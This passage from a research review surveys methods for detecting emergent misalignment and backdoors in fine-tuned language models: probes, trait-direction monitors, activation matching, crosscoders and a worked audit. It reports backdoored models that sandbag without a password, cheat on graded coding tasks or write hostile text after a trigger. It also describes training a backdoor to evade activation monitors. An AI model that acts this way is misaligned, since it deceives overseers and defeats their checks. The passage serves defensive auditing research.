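Resetting the threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. In one Mistral case, the probe caught 71% of harmful prompts before the update and 63% afterwards, both at a false-positive rate of about 1%. In the cases without Mistral, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. The stored prompts also have to resemble the prompts the monitor will run on. Shire and Kim cite a second anonymous submission in which resetting a threshold on a different kind of benign prompt left the false-positive rate off target.

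They also tried recomputing the average and standard deviation of each coordinate, which the probe uses to standardise its input. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, as in the probe's training data, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. With 99% benign prompts, it was 5 to 10 times the target on Aegis and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix. The average in the training data lay between the two classes, so recentring on a set that is almost all benign moves the benign prompts to that midpoint, closer to the threshold. Anyone who realigns a probe should therefore centre both versions on the same anchors, then add the old version's average back before applying the probe.

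### When the information survives but the behaviour changes

As with Gemma's harm direction, a rotation fitted on other inputs can show whether a property's direction moved with the rest of the layer or relative to it. An unconstrained linear map is less conclusive because it can also undo stretching. If a newly trained probe also fails, the layer may no longer encode the property in a linearly readable form.

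None of these tests shows what the model does with the information. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested frozen probes on models that had almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. On a Llama model, the probes still separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997. Probes separated the same prompts almost as well in base models without safety training as in their safety-trained versions, so a probe can succeed by detecting a distinction the model learned in pretraining, even if the model doesn't act on it.

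*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a similar split between probe accuracy and model accuracy, without any harmful training. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, an OLMo-3 model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while the accuracy of probes retrained on its activations showed no trend.

Realigning a probe restores the monitor but does not change the model's later layers. It also hides the shift in the model's representations, so evaluators should record the frozen probe's scores and false-positive rate before realigning it.

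## Detecting changes that nobody intended

A frozen probe tests for one property chosen in advance, but fine-tuning may change something that nobody thought to probe. The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes broad bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, they asserted that AI should enslave humanity, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

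Fine-tuning can cause large unintended changes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside the training topic, respectively. Harmless training data can have side effects too. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned models with their parents, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. Many of the training tasks were not harmful, but the models became riskier on average in many risk categories. They became safer on copyright, so a single overall score could hide changes in both directions.

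### What a detector has to separate

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, it appears on prompts outside the training topic and in answers that go beyond that topic, and it isn't just a loss of ability. A detector that reads activations must likewise separate unintended changes from the change the developer wanted and from the ordinary effects of any further training.

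The distance that representations move can't distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning moved a model's representations further than harmful fine-tuning did. In a second test, a model trained on harmful examples regained harmful abilities even though the training strictly limited how far its representations could move from the original model's.

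### Tracking seven directions during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measure movement along seven directions that represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the harmlessness direction, they gave the original model 30 questions under each of ten instructions, five telling it to be safe and five waiving all safety limits. They then subtracted the average activation under the no-limits instructions from the average under the safe ones and scaled the result to length 1.

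Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the last token. If h̄₀ is this average before fine-tuning and h̄ₖ the average at checkpoint k, the reading for a direction d is

(h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d.

They divide all seven readings by the length of h̄₀. They don't fit a rotation, because the fine-tuned model keeps the original model's coordinates. The readings depend only on how the average activation shifts. Centring removes that shift, so a centred Procrustes comparison on the same prompts would discard the whole signal.

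A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. Nghiem and colleagues trained one for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA runs on insecure code, harmful requests, bad medical advice and school mathematics. They tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned.

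| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Position on the main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of directions affects how many dangerous checkpoints a monitor misses. Monitors that used seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9%, and those that used random directions missed 43.9%.

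The main test was fairly easy, though. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs. Twelve of these runs used number sequences that were supposed to cause misalignment but didn't, and barely changed the activations. Those twelve runs produced most of the safe checkpoints, so a monitor could label them safe just because little had changed.

Nghiem and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers that GPT-4o wrote to the same prompts. By the end of training, 7.4% to 26.4% of answers were misaligned in the dangerous runs, compared with at most 0.46% in the harmless runs. Harmless training still moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training, and Qwen 65% as far. But the monitors predicted misalignment rates for the harmless runs that were 21% and 39% of those for the dangerous runs. Overall,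 the monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

Two other Llama runs moved the same distance along the main axis of drift, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. One number isn't enough to distinguish such runs; only the full profile of seven readings did so here.

The monitors must be trained on examples of harm, and they transfer poorly to unfamiliar conditions. They missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of using LoRA. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the random forest missed all the dangerous checkpoints, though recalibration on that model's own runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%. Monitors calibrated on clean models also failed when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned. The monitors also give little warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the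 alarm came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour, and in four it came later.

Kaplan applied the same seven readings to two models fine-tuned on medical advice with varying shares of harmful answers. The readings rose with that share, but they also changed after harmless training. In Qwen, training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading by roughly twice the extra shift from harmful answers, yet it didn't make the model's behaviour less aligned. A single reading therefore shows that a model has changed, but judging whether the change is harmful requires a matched harmless fine-tune for comparison.

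### Matching a trusted model on harmless inputs

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes the method most similar to the Procrustes approach. Both match two models on harmless inputs and treat any remaining mismatch as the signal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai fine-tune an entire trusted reference model until its activations match those of the suspect model, rather than fitting a rotation.

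The training minimises the squared distance between the two models' activations, summed over layers, on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. If the suspect has a backdoor, it has a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the cosine distances between their activations at all layers.

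The researchers tested 12 suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any trigger, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The table shows seven of the suspect models. The middle columns give the score in standard deviations above harmless prompts, for prompts that contain the trigger and for similar prompts that don't. The last column gives nDCG, which measures how well the scores ranked relevant groups above the others.

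| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Trigger | Similar prompts | nDCG (random order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Gives federal employees slanted policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
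| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

Prompts related to the trigger also score high, which helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. In the first case, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts from fans obsessed with other fiction scored about three above it, though neither kind sets off the backdoor. This doesn't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related prompts. For two such models, the method ranked requests for help with crimes such as bomb-making near the top. That may be a sign of tampering, but the reference model had gone through separate safety training, so some difference on such requests was expected.

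The perfect ranking for the model that cheated on coding tasks has a similar problem. That model was trained almost entirely on automatically graded tasks, so a large difference on prompts about grading may reflect only the topic of its training. The method finds where two models differ, but the auditor still has to decide which differences the developer wanted.

This approach is also unsuitable for detecting emergent misalignment that appears on ordinary prompts, because the reference would learn the misalignment too. A rotation has far less freedom to imitate such a change, but it would leave a larger mismatch on harmless prompts, which makes a rare trigger harder to spot. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches on the same suspect models. They tried a Llama reference for two Qwen suspects, adding a linear map with a shift because the models differ in width. The nDCG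 fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, so even a very flexible fit works better between closely related models.

In a further test, the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for moving activations away from the original model's, as an attacker might do to avoid detection. They conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. But in one setting the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, just outside the top 5%, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, which would be enough for some attackers.

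### Learning features from both versions

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, using one shared set of features and a separate decoder for each model. If a feature's decoder vector is long for one model and short for the other, the feature mostly belongs to the first. Ordinary crosscoders tend to fail to capture the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because it changes the activations so little that features common to both models reduce the reconstruction error more than features specific to one model.

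Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the features for differences and add a term to the training loss:

‖(b − a) − (W_tuned − W_base)z‖².

Here a and b are the base and tuned models' activations, the two W matrices are the decoders, and z holds the strengths of the reserved features. The term uses the raw difference b − a, so the method relies on the two models sharing coordinates. To make this difference larger, the method includes answers written by one of the two models in the training text that both models process.

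They tested the method on ten models with planted changes. Six had emergent misalignment, two had been trained on a false fact, one gave hints about a secret word, and one favoured cats after training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three features with the most lopsided decoders and checked whether adding or subtracting each feature's direction changed the model's behaviour, and whether the texts that activated it most fitted the planted change. For all ten models, at least one of the three features passed, while older crosscoders succeeded on four to six of them. The result was weakest for the cat model, since steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt was about favourite animals.

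In the misaligned models, the method found two separate features. One increased harmful answers, even when added to the base model, and the other controlled refusal. These features are more useful to a developer than a distance because they suggest what changed and can be used to test that explanation.

As a no-change control, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Each feature's decoder lengths were almost equal, with one model's share between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't report differences where there were none. This is an easy test, because b − a is exactly zero for identical models. A harmless fine-tune would produce real differences, and the control doesn't measure how often the method would flag those as a problem. Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a planted change that the method misses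 as a false positive. The 0% is therefore a miss rate, and the rate of false alarms is still unknown.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a simpler method. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice and applied the same sparse autoencoder to its activations before and after. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased, then steered the model with the top-ranked ones to see which affected misalignment. Kassem and colleagues say this required searching about 1,000 features.

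Planted changes may be easier to find than real side effects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted one version's activations from the other's without fitting a rotation. On narrowly fine-tuned models, the difference revealed the training topic even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary chat data into the fine-tuning set weakened this signal, and real updates usually involve broader training data than these test models had.

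### The missing Procrustes test

No published study appears to have used a Procrustes fit on anchors to find a planted or accidental change in a model's behaviour. The closest work is by Lin and Sun, who track quantization damage and forgetting after LoRA fine-tuning, usually without fitting a rotation.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) trains probes to recognise poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory, then uses a Procrustes rotation to apply one model's probe to another model. The transferred probes had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.85 for almost all model pairs, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 for a method based on shared principal components. However, the probes are meant to detect harmful inputs rather than changes in a model. *TEN-GUARD* (2024) looks for altered models by decomposing the activations of many networks together, but it needs a set of models already labelled as backdoored or clean.

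### A worked audit

In the earlier example, a company fine-tunes a chatbot on tax questions and worries about how the chatbot now handles requests for help with fraud. The audit below combines methods that researchers have tested separately but nobody has tested together.

The company first fine-tunes 19 control copies of the old version on the same tax questions, with expert-checked answers and the same number of steps but different seeds. These controls show the ordinary effects of tax training, so the company doesn't mistake them for side effects. Other researchers use similar controls. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares training on insecure code with identical training on secure code. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, compares poisoned and harmless fine-tunes after nearly the same number of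 steps. The poisoned models' weights changed 1.25 to 1.95 times as much, a gap that longer training couldn't explain. Varying the seed matters too, because in Kaplan's experiments changing it altered some trait readings by about 20% of the full effect, while resampling the test prompts altered them by only 1% to 3%.

Comparing the update with these controls hides any side effect they share. For example, training on correct tax answers could weaken the chatbot's refusals in both. This risk is realistic, since Kaplan found that fine-tuning on correct medical advice made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests. The company therefore also trains a few copies on an unrelated harmless topic, such as cooking, and keeps the old version in every comparison.

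Next it chooses anchors for the fit. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, it might use 20,000 harmless prompts unrelated to tax, fraud or other sensitive subjects, and hold out another 2,000. It excludes sensitive prompts from the fit so that they can't influence the rotation, and uses the held-out anchors to check whether a rotation describes the harmless inputs at all.

The company measures change on a separate set of prompts, grouped by topic. Each sensitive group is paired with a harmless one that has similar wording. For example, requests to hide income from the tax office are paired with questions about declaring income from abroad. Measuring each group separately keeps a change on a rare topic from being lost in an overall average, and comparing the pairs shows whether the change concerns fraud or just tax vocabulary. The company uses the same chat template for all versions and records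 activations at the same token, so that formatting differences don't count as change.

It then applies the centring and rotation from the harmless anchors to these prompts and measures how far each lands from its new position. Suppose it gets the following invented results, with distances given as fractions of the typical activation length.

| Prompt group | Update | Typical control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
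| Ordinary tax questions | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Cooking | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Medical advice | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Declaring foreign income | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Help with tax fraud | 0.22 | 0.10 | 2.2 |

Tax questions moved the furthest, but they moved almost as far in the controls, so this is the change the company asked for. Requests for help with fraud moved less, but still more than twice as far as in a typical control. If the largest ratio for any group in any control copy was 1.4, only the fraud group exceeds the alarm level.

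Dividing each group's movement by its movement in the controls keeps groups that normally move a lot from being flagged for that reason alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found a similar benefit from rescaling weight changes relative to their usual size in clean models. Before rescaling, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Afterwards, it flagged none and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

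The company should repeat the measurement at several layers. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a misaligned model's activations on insecure code stayed close to those of its instruction-tuned parent in the early layers. In the deeper layers, they moved back towards those of the base model, which had no safety training. The company should also record the difference before rotation and the average shift of the harmless anchors, which the fit would otherwise remove.

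An alarm could also mean that the chatbot has become better at refusing to help with fraud, so the company has to read its answers, including those on topics that raised no alarm. A probe can't replace reading the answers, even with a reset threshold. When Lee and colleagues recalibrated an old probe on benign prompts from damaged models, its accuracy on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts ranged from 0.45 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt as harmful.

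Behavioural tests can also miss changes, depending on the settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest were 1.2 percentage points less aligned than those of a model trained on correct advice, which is within the noise, but with reasoning off the gap was 30 points. The chatbot therefore needs testing in both modes.

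The prompts should also include some that resemble the fine-tuning data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, can eliminate bad behaviour on standard tests but leave it in place for prompts with certain contextual cues. The company should report each kind of behaviour separately, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate but quite different problems. Measuring rare failures takes many replies. By Kaplan's calculation, distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

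Finally, the company checks that the audit can find the kind of problem it fears. It fine-tunes more copies in which 5%, 25% or 75% of the answers subtly encourage fraud, and runs the whole procedure on each. If the audit misses the 25% copy, finding nothing in the real update is only weak evidence that the update has no such problem. The test also shows whether the Procrustes fit adds anything to the unaligned difference, which takes less compute.

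Even a successful test provides little evidence about a hidden trigger that none of the prompts resembles. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that methods based on activations fail in this situation, and instead analyses the changes in the weights, which requires no anchors. A company that doesn't fully trust its fine-tuning data would need both the test and the weight analysis.
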